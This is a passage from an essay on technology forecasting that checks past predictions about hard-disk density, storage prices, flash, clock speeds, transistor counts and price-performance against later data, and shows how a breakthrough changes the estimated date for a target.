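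IHS iSuppli, an independent market researcher, forecast slower growth but was little more accurate. It expected density to grow 19% a year, from 744 gigabits per square inch in 2011 to 1,800 in 2016, according to CDRinfo's *Hard Drive Densities To Double by 2016*. Lauhoff's (2025) survey puts density at about 1,800 gigabits per square inch in 2024, so the increase took thirteen years instead of five.

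Heat-assisted recording may be speeding up growth again. The IBM figures rose 18% from 2024 to 2025, about twice the average rate since 2012. TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (2026) reports that Seagate's largest drive holds 44 TB and that the company plans to send drives of more than 50 TB to customers for testing in late 2027. Western Digital has 40 TB drives in customer testing and projects 100 TB by 2029. Going from 40 TB in 2026 to 100 TB in 2029 would take 36% growth a year, and one year of 18% growth is not enough evidence that even half that rate will last.

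### Twenty years of doubling every year

In 2002, the science writer Brian Hayes noticed that disk capacity had doubled every year since 1997. He had just replaced a 3 GB drive with one of 120 GB. At that rate, drives would reach 120 TB by about 2012 and a petabyte (1,000 TB) by 2016. *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?* (Hayes 2016) reports that the largest drives in 2016 held 10 TB and that density was three orders of magnitude below the extended trend.

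Hayes thought it made more sense to ask what had caused the surge than what had caused the slowdown. He attributed the surge to better read heads and then perpendicular recording, and wrote that nothing comparable had followed. On this view, a five-year record from the middle of a surge was a bad sample. But a longer record would not have made his forecast accurate. The table below starts from 33 gigabits per square inch at the end of 2001 and extends three growth rates that a forecaster could have found in the data by then.

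| Years from which the forecaster takes the rate | Growth a year | Forecast for 2025, gigabits per square inch | Times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | 100% | 550 million | 260,000 |
| 1956–2001 | 45% | 230,000 | 110 |
| 1971–1991 | 25% | 7,000 | 3.3 |

The forty-five-year average gives a much better forecast than the five-year trend, but it is still too high by a factor of a hundred. Even a forecast based on the slowest twenty years on record would have been too high. Hayes wrote in 2016 that growth had returned to its pace in the 1970s and 1980s, but it has since averaged well under half that pace.

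Hayes based his second forecast on the longer record, in which density had risen by seven orders of magnitude in fifty years, or tenfold every seven years. He guessed that going from 10 TB to a petabyte would take about 15 years, with "big error bars". At tenfold every seven years, the largest drive would hold about 270 TB in 2026, but it holds 44 TB. Capacity has therefore grown about 16% a year since 2016, faster than density because manufacturers also put more platters in each drive. If capacity kept growing at 16%, the petabyte drive would arrive around 2047 instead of 2031.

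MIT Technology Review's *The Other Exponentials* (2004) used the shortest baseline, a single doubling. A $400 iPod, Apple's portable music player, held 10 GB in 2003 and 20 GB in early 2004. The article calculated that if capacity kept doubling every year, it would grow by a factor of about a million in twenty years, and people would carry 20 petabytes in their pockets. The largest mainstream phones of 2024 held 1 TB, 20,000 times less than forecast, and cost far more than $400. Going from 20 GB to 1 TB is a 50-fold increase, or about 22% a year, with a doubling every three and a half years.

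With two data points a year apart, nobody can tell a trend from a single product update. The article also predicted how people would use the storage, and expected a teenager in 2024 to carry every film ever made. Streaming later let teenagers watch films from large libraries without storing them. Hayes, who had not foreseen streaming either, thought streaming and cloud storage had reduced demand for large drives at home. Manufacturers have less reason to keep up an expensive trend when customers have less use for more capacity.

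### Prices fell more slowly, then rose

*The Medium-Term Prospects for Long-Term Storage Systems* (Rosenthal, 2016) reports that the cost of storing a byte on disk fell by 30 to 40% a year for about thirty years. The decline slowed in 2010. In 2011, floods in Thailand cut the world's supply of disk drives by nearly half, and prices nearly doubled before slowly coming down. By 2014, disk storage cost more than seven times what it would have cost if the earlier trend had continued. Rosenthal did not accept the floods as the whole explanation, because the slowdown began before them.

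He also reported a projection that by 2020 the gap would reach a factor of 130 if costs fell 20% a year until then, and 300 if they fell 10%. These factors depend heavily on how fast costs would have fallen had the earlier trend continued. The gap could grow from 7 to between 130 and 300 in six years only if costs on that trend halved every year, which is faster than Rosenthal's own 30 to 40%. At 40%, the gap in 2020 would be a factor of about 40 to 80. Any claim that a technology is some multiple behind its trend should therefore include the trend's rate.

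For an archivist, the slowdown changes the whole cost of a promise. Suppose storing a collection costs $1,000 in the first year, and the cost falls by a fixed fraction d every year after that. Ignoring interest, the total over a very long time is $1,000 divided by d:

- at 40% a year, $2,500
- at 30%, $3,300
- at 13%, $7,700
- at 5%, $20,000

At the old rates, an archivist who was wrong by ten percentage points needed $800 more, but at the new rates a similar mistake can multiply the bill. Rosenthal's fuller model, which covers a hundred years and discounts future spending, also showed costs climbing steeply once the yearly decline drops below 20%.

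Since 2012 the cost of disk storage has fallen much more slowly than that. Lauhoff and Shahidi put the decline at 13% a year up to 2025, when disk storage sold for about $15 per terabyte. A 13% fall in cost means 15% more storage per dollar. Density grew only 8.5% a year over the same period, so manufacturers must have also cut costs in other ways.

In Farmer and Lafond's terms, the drift weakened from −0.58 to −0.14, a structural break almost as large as the hypothetical break to −0.10. Costs take 12 years to fall a thousandfold at the earlier drift and 50 years at the later one.

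In 2026 the price per terabyte began to rise for at least one large manufacturer. Mellor (2026), in *Seagate HAMRing customers*, reported in July that Seagate's revenue per terabyte was increasing. Data centres for AI and cloud services were buying so many drives that the company had already allocated most of its high-capacity output well into 2028, and Maruccia described consumers struggling to find new drives. TechSpot reports that Seagate expects rising density to keep its own costs roughly flat while it produces more capacity. The price rise may not last through the next decade, since the one after the Thai floods reversed. But while prices rise, g is negative and the formula cannot give a crossing date, because the technology is moving away from its target.

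### Flash overtakes disk

The 2005 Scientific American profile described tiny disk drives replacing flash memory, which stores bits as electric charge on a chip and has no moving parts. It predicted that disks would soon move into phones, cameras and household appliances, and that within a few years the average American would own 10 to 20 of them. The Register noted in 2014 that flash had instead replaced the small disks.

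Four years after the profile, Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives—What Comes Next?*, compared disks with 13 possible successors as they might stand in 2020. They assumed that disk density would grow 40% a year, so that a two-platter laptop drive would hold about 40 TB and cost about $40 in 2020. A news report on the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gave the capacity as more than 14 TB, so the two published figures differ almost threefold.

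Disks fell short of both versions of the forecast. Rosenthal quotes a price of about $27 per terabyte in late 2020, so $40 bought about 1.5 TB. Yet Kryder and Kim's main conclusion, that solid-state technologies would struggle to match disks on cost per terabyte, held up. Rosenthal's source estimated that, even on generous assumptions, the latest flash technology would only bring flash down to about $85 per terabyte. Kryder and Kim greatly overestimated how much disks would improve, but the gap between disks and flash was wide enough that their ranking was still correct.

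Flash density grew 31% a year between 2012 and 2025. Calculating backwards with the IBM growth rates gives 2012 densities of about 560 gigabits per square inch for flash and about 740 for disk. In 2016, Hayes reported that flash had passed disk, with a laboratory demonstration of 2.7 terabits per square inch, and that Samsung had announced a 15 TB flash drive, which had more capacity than any disk on sale. In 2025, flash density was about 18,600 gigabits per square inch, nearly nine times that of disk.

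Kryder and Kim had expected technical limits to stop flash from improving before 2020. Manufacturers kept increasing its density by stacking layers of memory cells on one chip, which adds bits per square inch without shrinking the cells any further. Micron reached 176 layers in 2020.

Higher density has not made flash cheaper than disk. In March 2016, Rosenthal quoted a SanDisk executive's prediction that flash would "very soon" be cheaper, and disputed it. Flash cost nearly ten times as much per terabyte as disk in 2009, and still cost four to five times as much in 2025. Manufacturers shipped about 1,645 exabytes (million terabytes) of disk that year and about 1,000 of flash. If prices kept falling at their average rates since 2012, 17% a year for flash and 13% for disk, they would meet in about 32 years. This date is unreliable because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain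 rates. If flash prices fell 15% a year instead of 17%, they would meet disk prices in about 65 years.

### A petabyte platter and a box of memory cards

The choice of technology can matter more than the choice of growth rate. Suppose a novelist in 2015 wanted to know when a single disk platter would hold a petabyte. Laptop platters held about 0.6 TB in 2014, so capacity would have to grow by a factor of about 1,667. At 15% a year, that would take 53 years, until 2067.

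On this trend, a platter would hold 3.2 TB by 2026. Seagate's 44 TB drives hold 4.4 TB per platter, assuming that they have ten platters like the planned 50 TB model. But these are 3.5-inch platters, and laptop drives use 2.5-inch ones. Capacity rises with the square of the diameter, so a laptop platter of the same density would hold about 2.2 TB. That is growth of a little under 12% a year, and at this rate the petabyte platter would arrive in about 2081. At 8.5%, the average growth in density since 2012, it would take 91 years from 2014.

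The novelist might instead have asked when 100 petabytes would fit into 1,500 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a large carton of milk. In 2015, a microSD memory card could hold 200 GB and took up 0.165 cubic centimetres. Storing 100 petabytes would have taken 500,000 cards totalling 82,500 cubic centimetres, 55 times the available space. Density would have to grow 55-fold, which takes 29 years at 15% annual growth and 12 years at 40%, giving 2044 or 2027. The estimate is rough because removing the cards' casings would save space, but half a million chips would also need room for wiring and cooling.

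Cards of 2 TB are now on sale, and 50,000 of them would fill 8,250 cubic centimetres, which is still 5.5 times the target volume. The tenfold gain since 2015 is about 23% a year. At that rate, the remaining gap would close in about 2034, between the two original dates.

A novelist who assumed the device would contain hard disks would get a very different answer. Storing 100 petabytes on 44 TB drives would take nearly 2,300 of them. Each 3.5-inch drive takes up about 390 cubic centimetres, so together they would fill almost 600 times the permitted volume. If capacity per drive grew 8.5% a year, enough drives to hold 100 petabytes would not fit until about 2104.

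## What happened to forecasts of transistor counts, clock speeds and computing prices?

People have used the name "Moore's law" for several trends. Moore remarked in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that it had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. For about thirty years this did little harm, because transistors became smaller, faster and cheaper and used less power, all at the same time. The trends then slowed at different dates, so a forecaster who was right about one could be badly wrong about another.

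| Measure | Before the bend | After the bend | State in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | doubling about every 2 years | little change so far | about 200 billion, on two joined chips |
| Transistors per unit of area | doubling every 2.2 years until 2002 | slower in stages, recently 5–7% a year | "2 nm" process in production |
| Clock speed | 35% a year, 1991–2001 | under 3% a year since 2005 | about 6 GHz for short periods |
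| Operations per unit of energy | doubling every 1.6 years | doubling about every 2.6 years | about 2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule |
| Cost per transistor | falling up to 27% a year | roughly flat since the mid-2010s | flat or rising |
| Computation per dollar | about 50% a year until the mid-2000s | about 25–40% a year | AI chips near that rate, consumer graphics cards well below it |

### Why clock speed stopped

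A processor's clock sends out regular pulses, and the circuits complete one small step per pulse. Young (2005), in *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*, lists clock speeds of 100 MHz in 1991, 400 MHz in 1997, 2 GHz in 2001 and 3.8 GHz in 2005. Growth reached 50% a year between 1997 and 2001. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop processor could run at 6.2 GHz for short periods, only 1.6 times the 2005 speed.

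In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001), then a senior executive at Intel, put the growth in clock speed over the previous decade at 50-fold. He attributed a factor of about 13 to better manufacturing and about 4 to better design. Designers had split the work on each instruction into more and shorter steps, so each step fitted into a shorter clock period.

This splitting would soon have stopped adding speed even if heat had not been a problem. The chip industry's shared roadmap, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, measured the clock period in delays of a simple standard circuit. The period was about 32 delays in the manufacturing generation of 1999 and about 25 in the next. Engineers cannot generate a clean pulse below six to eight delays, and shortening the period from 32 delays to 8 would double the clock speed only twice. Moore had removed a similar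 source of growth, "cleverness", from his forecast in 1975.

The contribution from manufacturing depended on Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. A circuit uses energy each time it charges or discharges a transistor. The power used by switching, per unit of chip area, is proportional to

N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors in that area, C is the capacitance of each (the charge it takes per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former value. Twice as many transistors then fit into the same area, each has 0.7 times the capacitance, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also falls to 0.7 of its former value, its square halves and the power per unit of area stays the same.

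| Effect of one shrink | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area (N) | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each (C) | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared (V²) | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency (f) | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 |

As long as engineers could lower the voltage, each generation of smaller transistors gave them twice as many transistors and a 40% faster clock without extra heat. At a fixed voltage, three such generations would make a chip produce eight times as much heat per unit of area.

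Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control electrode passes a threshold. It switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage must lower the threshold as well. But a transistor below its threshold is never completely off. At room temperature, the leakage current changes by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts, however small the transistor is. Lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts can therefore raise leakage a hundredfold. Once chips had a hundred million transistors, leakage produced a large part of their heat, so engineers could not lower the threshold much further.

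Current also leaked through the gate's insulating layer of silicon dioxide, which had become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. Small manufacturing flaws made the leakage problem worse. Naffziger (2006) showed that chips of the same design might differ by 25% in speed and more than threefold in leakage.

With a fixed voltage, a faster clock produced more heat, and affordable cooling limited a processor to between about 100 and 200 watts. Raising the clock beyond a chip's normal speed also takes a higher voltage. If the voltage has to rise in proportion, power rises with the cube of the frequency, so a 20% faster clock uses 73% more power. A core running at 80% of the speed and voltage uses about half the power, so two of them can do up to 1.6 times the work of one full-speed core for the same heat. From about 2005, manufacturers used their extra transistors for more cores instead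 of faster ones.

Users benefit from several processors on a chip only if their software can divide its work among them. Gelsinger had recommended this design in 2001, partly because of Pollack's rule, his colleague Fred Pollack's observation that doubling the area of a single processor makes it only about 1.4 times as fast.

The end of Dennard scaling also slowed gains in energy efficiency. Each shrink cut the energy per switch (proportional to C × V²) to about 0.35 of its former value when the voltage fell too, but cuts it only to 0.7 when the voltage is fixed. At one shrink every two years, efficiency would double every 1.3 years in the first case and every four years in the second. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, though the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. By Nvidia's specifications, its A100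 chip of 2020 performs about 0.8 trillion 16-bit operations per joule and its B200 of 2024 about 2.25 trillion. That is also a doubling every 2.6 years, so designers have made up part of what they lost when the voltage stopped falling.

### Twenty gigahertz by 2007

Intel's forecasts of clock speed went wrong in both directions. In 1989 its engineers extrapolated twenty years of data to 2000 and forecast a processor with 50 million transistors and a clock speed of more than 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 of late 2000 had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz. The forecast was slightly too high for transistors and six times too low for clock speed. Yu (1996) had already attributed the shortfall in transistors to Intel's plan for a smaller, more affordable chip.

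Gelsinger concluded that Intel had clearly underestimated how much frequency and performance could increase. He forecast a billion transistors and 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. In the same paper, he calculated the power that processors would need if the trends of the previous thirty years continued, called the result prohibitive, and wrote that "business as usual" would not work. He had correctly identified the obstacle but did not account for it in his clock forecast. IT World Canada later reported that he forecast 15 GHz for 2010, shortly before Intel launched its 3 GHz Pentium 4.

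Intel's laboratories made similar forecasts. In 2000 the company claimed that chips would run at 10 GHz on less than one volt by 2005 (AnandTech, *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*). According to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, the Pentium 4 of the time needed 1.7 volts, and the future chips would have at least 400 million transistors. Six months later Intel (2001) announced transistors with 20-nanometre structures and expected them to give processors a billion transistors and nearly 20 GHz, again at under one volt, in about 2007.

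| Forecast | For | Clock forecast | Roughly what Intel sold for desktops | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz | 6 times too low |
| Intel, 2000 | 2005 | 10 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 2.6 times too high |
| Intel, 2001 | 2007 | nearly 20 GHz | 3 GHz | almost 7 times too high |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | 3.6 GHz | 6–8 times too high |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4 GHz | 7 times too high |

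Much of the rest of Intel's 2001 forecast came true. The company planned to have a 45 nm manufacturing process and a new insulating material for the gate by about 2007, and it had both that year. eWeek's *Intel Looks to 1 Billion-Transistor Chip* reported that Intel expected its first such processor in 2007. Intel's Itanium server chip had 1.7 billion transistors a year earlier, in 2006, but ran at only 1.6 GHz. Desktop processors of the 45 nm generation often still needed more than one volt. The errors about voltage and clock speed are really the same error, because a forecaster who expected the voltage to keep falling would also have expected the clock speed to keep rising.

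The roadmap's figure for 2016 comes from a table in Kahng (2002), which also gives 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 19.3 GHz for 2013. The forecasts amount to growth of about 17% a year, far slower than in the late 1990s and close to what faster transistors alone would bring. The roadmap's editors had evidently allowed for the end of step-splitting, but not for the limit on heat.

Chips at first met or beat the roadmap's clock-speed targets. Design And Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* reported that chipmakers were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the 1999 edition had projected for 2001. The same edition projected 2.5 GHz for 2002, and Intel passed 3 GHz before the end of that year. In July 2005, after Intel's clock speeds had stalled, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments described the new roadmap proposal as "significantly more aggressive" on several measures,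 according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). The 2005 edition still projected that clock speeds would rise 17% a year until 2022. The 2007 edition cut this rate to about 8% and for the first time listed maximum power as a separate limit, and the 2011 edition assumed only about 4%.

Roadmap figures were partly targets for suppliers, so a missed figure is not quite a failed forecast. But other people used them as forecasts, or even as data. The futurist Ray Kurzweil charted clock speeds in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, cites price studies for 1976 to 1999 and the 2002 roadmap for 2001 to 2016. More than a decade of the line was projected, and processors in those years never reached those speeds.

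### More transistors, at a price

Forecasts of transistor counts were much more accurate. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors (Intel, 2003). By 2000 the count had reached 42 million, which is 14 doublings in 29 years, or one every two years. Gelsinger's fuller data gave a doubling time of 1.96 years. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors, another 12 doublings in 24 years, so the average pace hardly changed.

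This comparison makes the trend look stronger than it was. The Pentium 4 was a desktop chip of about two square centimetres, whereas the B200 is a data-centre processor that joins two chips with a total area of about sixteen square centimetres. This eightfold increase in area accounts for three of the twelve doublings, so transistor density doubled only about every 2.6 years. Gelsinger's processors had also been growing, but only by 7% a year.

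Growth in transistor density slowed later than growth in clock speed, and more gradually. *Moore's Law, past and future* tracks the smallest area a transistor can occupy in each manufacturing generation, calculated from the spacing of gates and wires. Density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002 and slightly more slowly until 2009. A redesigned transistor, the finFET, then prolonged the trend for about another decade. Its current-carrying channel stands up from the chip as a fin, so the gate controls it from several sides.

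Growth has slowed markedly since 2020. The leading manufacturer, TSMC, began volume production of its "2 nm" process in late 2025. It advertises that a typical chip is at least 15% denser than with a process two to three years older, a gain of 5 to 7% a year. The 2023 edition of the IEEE's roadmap, the successor to the industry's earlier one, forecasts a doubling of density around 2031 from stacking the two kinds of transistor in a logic circuit on top of each other. After that, it forecasts that chips will gain more layers but transistors will not shrink further.

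Brooks thinks Moore's law is over after fifty years. He compares a digital signal to a pile of sand on a table. A circuit only has to detect whether the pile is there, so engineers could keep halving it until a single grain was left. Adding layers to a chip avoids this limit, but a manufacturer has to make each layer, so it doesn't automatically make transistors cheaper as shrinking them once did.

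The cost per transistor is closely related to what Moore wrote about in 1965, which was the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. If the cost per square centimetre of finished chip had stayed constant, doubling the density every 2.2 years would have cut the cost per transistor by 27% a year. That area became more expensive, so the actual decline was somewhat slower. By 2014 some people in the industry expected the 28 nm generation to remain the cheapest per transistor for years.

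Manufacturers don't publish the figures that would show whether cost per transistor is still falling. If the newest process fits 15% more transistors into the same area, cost per transistor falls only if a finished wafer, the silicon disc that is cut into chips, costs less than 15% more. Press estimates of the price increase from TSMC's 3 nm wafers to its 2 nm wafers range from about 10% to over 50%, so cost per transistor is at best falling slightly and may well be rising. If Moore's law refers to the number of components per chip at which each component costs least, its steady growth probably ended around ten years ago, even though the transistor count on the largest processors has kept doubling.

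### A forecast for 2025

In 2013 Google published extrapolations based on the industry's roadmap tables. Benard (2013), in *Moore's Law, Part 3*, predicted that by 2025 a microprocessor would have about 100 billion transistors, a terabyte of working memory would cost less than $100, and 4-terabit flash memory chips would be in production.

The first prediction came true, at least for the largest processors. By Apple's count, its M3 Max laptop processor of 2023 had 92 billion transistors on one chip, and each half of Nvidia's B200 has 104 billion. Ordinary desktop processors have far fewer. The flash prediction was double the 2 terabits that the largest flash chips in production held in 2025.

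Benard's forecast of "less than $100" for a terabyte of working memory was wrong by much more. In mid-2025 a terabyte cost roughly $2,000 to $3,000, or 20 to 30 times the forecast, and a shortage then more than doubled prices by early 2026. Benard cited a roadmap estimate of 0.002 microcents per bit for about 2025, which comes to $160 for the 8 trillion bits in a terabyte. The roadmap estimate was too low by more than a factor of ten, and rounding it down to less than $100 added a little to the error. If a terabyte costs $2,500 and memory per dollar improves 15% a year, the price will reach $100 after about 23 years.

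Processors and memory chips both consist of transistors on silicon, but each bit of working memory also needs a capacitor that stores enough charge to be read reliably. Brooks points out that Moore's 1965 article had excluded this kind of component. Storing a given amount of energy takes a certain number of atoms, so engineers cannot keep halving the capacitor's size. Benard's price forecast treated memory as if it would improve like logic. The roadmap committees had also been too optimistic, although they knew the difference well.

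### Tenfold or a thousandfold by 2030?

Buyers of computation care less about transistors than about price-performance, the operations per second they get for a dollar. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, computing power grew about 50% a year, according to *Moore's Law, past and future*. Studies of more recent processors typically find that price-performance doubles every two to three years, or grows 26 to 41% a year.

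Kurzweil had drawn a much longer chart of price-performance, starting in 1900. Its points bend upwards on a logarithmic scale, so he described the growth as super-exponential, meaning that the doubling time shrinks. In 2023 a forecaster added a new graphics card to the chart, fitted a super-exponential curve and estimated that year's doubling time at 0.93 years. He calculated that computation would become nearly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times cheaper under ordinary exponential growth.

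The tenfold gain corresponds to a doubling every 2.1 years and the thousandfold gain to one every 0.7 years. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years would give only about a 185-fold gain. The super-exponential curve took 123 years to bring the doubling time down to 0.93 years, so it would hardly shorten it enough by 2030 to produce a thousandfold gain, and it seems to imply a few hundredfold at most. The forecaster called his numbers rough, and his main point, that the two curves differ by orders of magnitude, is correct.

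He argues for the longer chart because a fit to recent years captures only one technology, which eventually flattens out. On his chart, anyone who extended a plain exponential by a decade during the last century would have repeatedly forecast too little growth. Critics replied that he had no theoretical reason for this type of curve and that it ignored physical limits on transistors. He answered that chips could get cheaper even if they did not get faster, as demand for AI increased production.

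Prices since 2023 do not support the super-exponential curve. The new point on his chart was AMD's RX 7600, a graphics card that performed about 21.5 trillion operations a second for $270, or 80 billion per dollar. In 2025 AMD launched the RX 9060 XT, which performed 25.6 trillion for $299, or 86 billion per dollar, a gain of 8% in two years. Over the same period, the exponential forecast implied a gain of about 90%, and the super-exponential forecast implied more than a fourfold increase. Nvidia's flagship cards of 2022 and 2025, at $1,600 and about $2,000, both offered about 52 billion operations per dollar. For the super-exponential curve to hold, a $300 card would have had to perform over 200 trillion operations a second by 2026, about twice as many as Nvidia's $2,000 card.

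AI chips improved faster. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and cost around $30,000. The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, and Nvidia's chief executive put its price at $30,000 to $40,000. Price-performance rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 in two years, close to the exponential forecast of 1.9 and well below the super-exponential one.

Buyers who can use less precise numbers got a larger improvement, because the B200 also works with 4-bit numbers, while the H100 goes no lower than 8 bits. *Moore's Law, past and future* attributes much of the H100's improvement to more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic. But this source of growth is limited, like the splitting of instructions into shorter steps. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 can double the speed each time, but only two more halvings are possible before a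 number is down to a single bit.

The data therefore favour the tenfold forecast for AI chips, while consumer cards are on course for much less. Launch prices and peak speeds are crude measures. Two or three years is too short a period to establish a long-run rate, but long enough to reject a doubling time under one year, because the curves had already diverged by a factor of at least two. Demand for AI increased production, as the 2023 forecaster expected, but it also let manufacturers charge high prices.

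### Fifty years of announced endings

Engineers began to predict the end of transistor scaling within a few years of Moore's first article. Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, calculated the smallest size at which the common type of transistor would still work. In such a transistor, current flows through a channel between two contacts, the source and the drain, each surrounded by a thin region without free charge. If the channel is too short, the two regions touch and current flows regardless of the gate voltage.

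Engineers can make these regions thinner by adding more impurities to the silicon. The gate then needs a stronger electric field to switch the transistor, and a field somewhat above 6 million volts per centimetre destroys the silicon dioxide under the gate. Hoeneisen and Mead took half that value as the safe maximum. They also ruled out oxide layers thinner than 5 nanometres, because electrons would tunnel through them.

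For a 2-volt supply, they found minimum channel lengths of 0.24 and 0.41 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) for the two transistors of a simple circuit, about a tenth of the smallest length then in use. At these lengths, a square centimetre could hold 10 to 100 million transistors, roughly a thousand times the existing number per chip. With the number per chip still doubling every year, they expected the industry to reach the limit within a decade.

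The industry took much longer than predicted to get there, and then went further. According to Young's figures, Intel was manufacturing at 0.35 microns in 1997 and 0.13 microns in 2001. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors on 1.12 square centimetres, slightly above the predicted range. The date was wrong partly because growth slowed to a doubling every two years soon after the paper appeared.

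Hoeneisen and Mead had warned that they were considering only silicon transistors "as we know them today". That caveat does not fully explain why their limit failed, because the transistors that Intel announced in 2001 still used silicon dioxide, in a layer just three atoms thick, about a fifth of the supposed minimum. The physics of tunnelling had not changed, but engineers had accepted far more leakage than Hoeneisen and Mead thought tolerable. Charap and colleagues made a similar mistake with disks by taking the tolerable level of noise as given.

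Other numbers in the 1972 paper held up well. Hoeneisen and Mead gave 0.02 microns as the shortest possible channel under the best assumptions, and manufacturers switched from flat transistors to finFETs at gate lengths not far above that. They also wrote that heat would limit circuit frequency rather than transistor size, which is what happened thirty years later. They calculated that densely packed one-volt circuits would produce 0.32 watts per square centimetre at 10 MHz, which scales to about 120 watts per square centimetre at 3.8 GHz. Intel's 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 was rated at 115 watts, or about 100 watts per square centimetre. The match is partly luck, because real processors use higher voltages and switch only a fraction of their transistors in each clock cycle. Still, someone in 1972 could have estimated the maximum clock speed to the right order of magnitude.

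People made similar predictions about lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* reports that optical lithography was declared finished first in 1977 and again in 1986. *More on Moore* (2005) quotes a warning that lines narrower than 0.2 microns would need radiation "that is absorbed by almost everything". Manufacturers put off this problem for some twenty years by printing much finer lines with ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres, and changed to a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres only around 2020. Lenses do absorb that radiation, so the new machines focus it entirely with mirrors.

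Some forecasters in the 1980s did better by simply extending the trend. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) noted that the smallest features had shrunk by 13% a year since 1958 and projected 0.1 microns for about 2000. Intel's process was at 0.13 microns in 2001, so the projection was only a few years early.

The 1999 industry roadmap gave a good date and cause for a slowdown, but for the wrong trend. Its editors marked technical problems without a known solution in red, and the red entries formed a "Red Brick Wall" at about 100 nanometres that could block further scaling by 2005. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* recounts that the 2001 edition brought the date forward to 2003. Transistors kept shrinking, and the Computer History Museum's *1974* reports features below 100 nanometres by 2006. But clock speed stalled in those years, largely because of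 leakage, one of the problems behind the wall. Dennard had mentioned leakage as an exception to his scaling rules in 1974.

Later forecasters did no better at predicting transistor size. Fortune (2024) describes experts who expected shrinking to end in 2010, when the leading process was 28 nm, and others who expected it to end in 2020, at 5 nm. The industry has since moved beyond both, but recent process names exaggerate how much transistors have shrunk. Until the finFET, the name of a process was related to the length of the gate. Since then it has been a marketing label. Gates in the newest processes are still more than 10 nanometres long, so the prediction that they could not shrink below 5 nanometres has not yet been proved wrong.

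Physics World quotes Moore as saying that he could never see past the next couple of chip generations, after which there always seemed to be a wall, "but those walls keep receding." But he thought nobody would get around the limit set by the size of atoms. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law*, an executive named Mayberry explained why the industry had passed earlier limits. He said that a single technology does run into limits, but the industry had modified its technology every five to seven years for forty years. Hoeneisen and Mead could calculate the limits of the transistor they knew, but they could not predict how many times engineers would replace parts of it.

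## How does a breakthrough change a long-range estimate?

An invention that replaces part of a technology can move a crossing date in four ways. It can raise the level once, as when a new read head doubles a disk's density. It can make the technology improve faster from then on. It can lift the ceiling at which growth would have stopped. Or it can reduce the level that the project needs, which brings the date nearer without any change in the hardware. One invention may do several of these at once.

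### How many years a breakthrough saves

Suppose an invention multiplies the level by a factor J overnight, and growth then continues at its old rate. The trend now has to supply only the rest of the required gain, R/J, so the wait becomes

ln(R/J) / ln(1 + g) = ln(R) / ln(1 + g) − ln(J) / ln(1 + g)

The jump therefore saves ln(J) / ln(1 + g) years. A hundredfold jump saves 33 years at 15% growth and 14 years at 40%. The saving doesn't depend on R, so it is the same for near and distant targets. Nor does it depend on when the jump comes, as long as that is before the crossing.

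At 1% growth, the same hundredfold jump shortens the wait by 463 years. Slow trends produce the most distant dates, and a single invention can move those dates by centuries. But at every growth rate, a hundredfold jump still removes two thirds of the wait for a thousandfold gain, whether that wait is 21 years or 700.

A lower requirement has the same effect, because needing a hundredth as much brings the date forward as much as having a hundred times as much. A lasting increase in the growth rate, by contrast, shortens only the wait remaining when it happens, and it saves more years on distant targets than on near ones.

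| Breakthrough | Wait for a thousandfold gain | Wait for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, growth stays at 15% | 49 years | 99 years |
| Level jumps a hundredfold | 16 years | 66 years |
| Requirement falls a hundredfold | 16 years | 66 years |
| Growth rises to 40% after ten years | 26 years | 47 years |

A higher ceiling changes the estimate only if the target was above the old ceiling, in which case it can make the target reachable. For example, growth of 15% a year that stops at 500 times today's level never achieves a thousandfold gain. If engineers raise the ceiling to 5,000 times today's level before the technology reaches the old one, the gain arrives after 49 years, as if there had been no ceiling. If they raise it ten years after growth has stopped, the gain arrives after 59. A lower requirement can also make the target reachable. If the project turns out to need only a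 400-fold gain, the old technology can deliver that in 43 years.

### Thirteen centuries that took about twenty-five years

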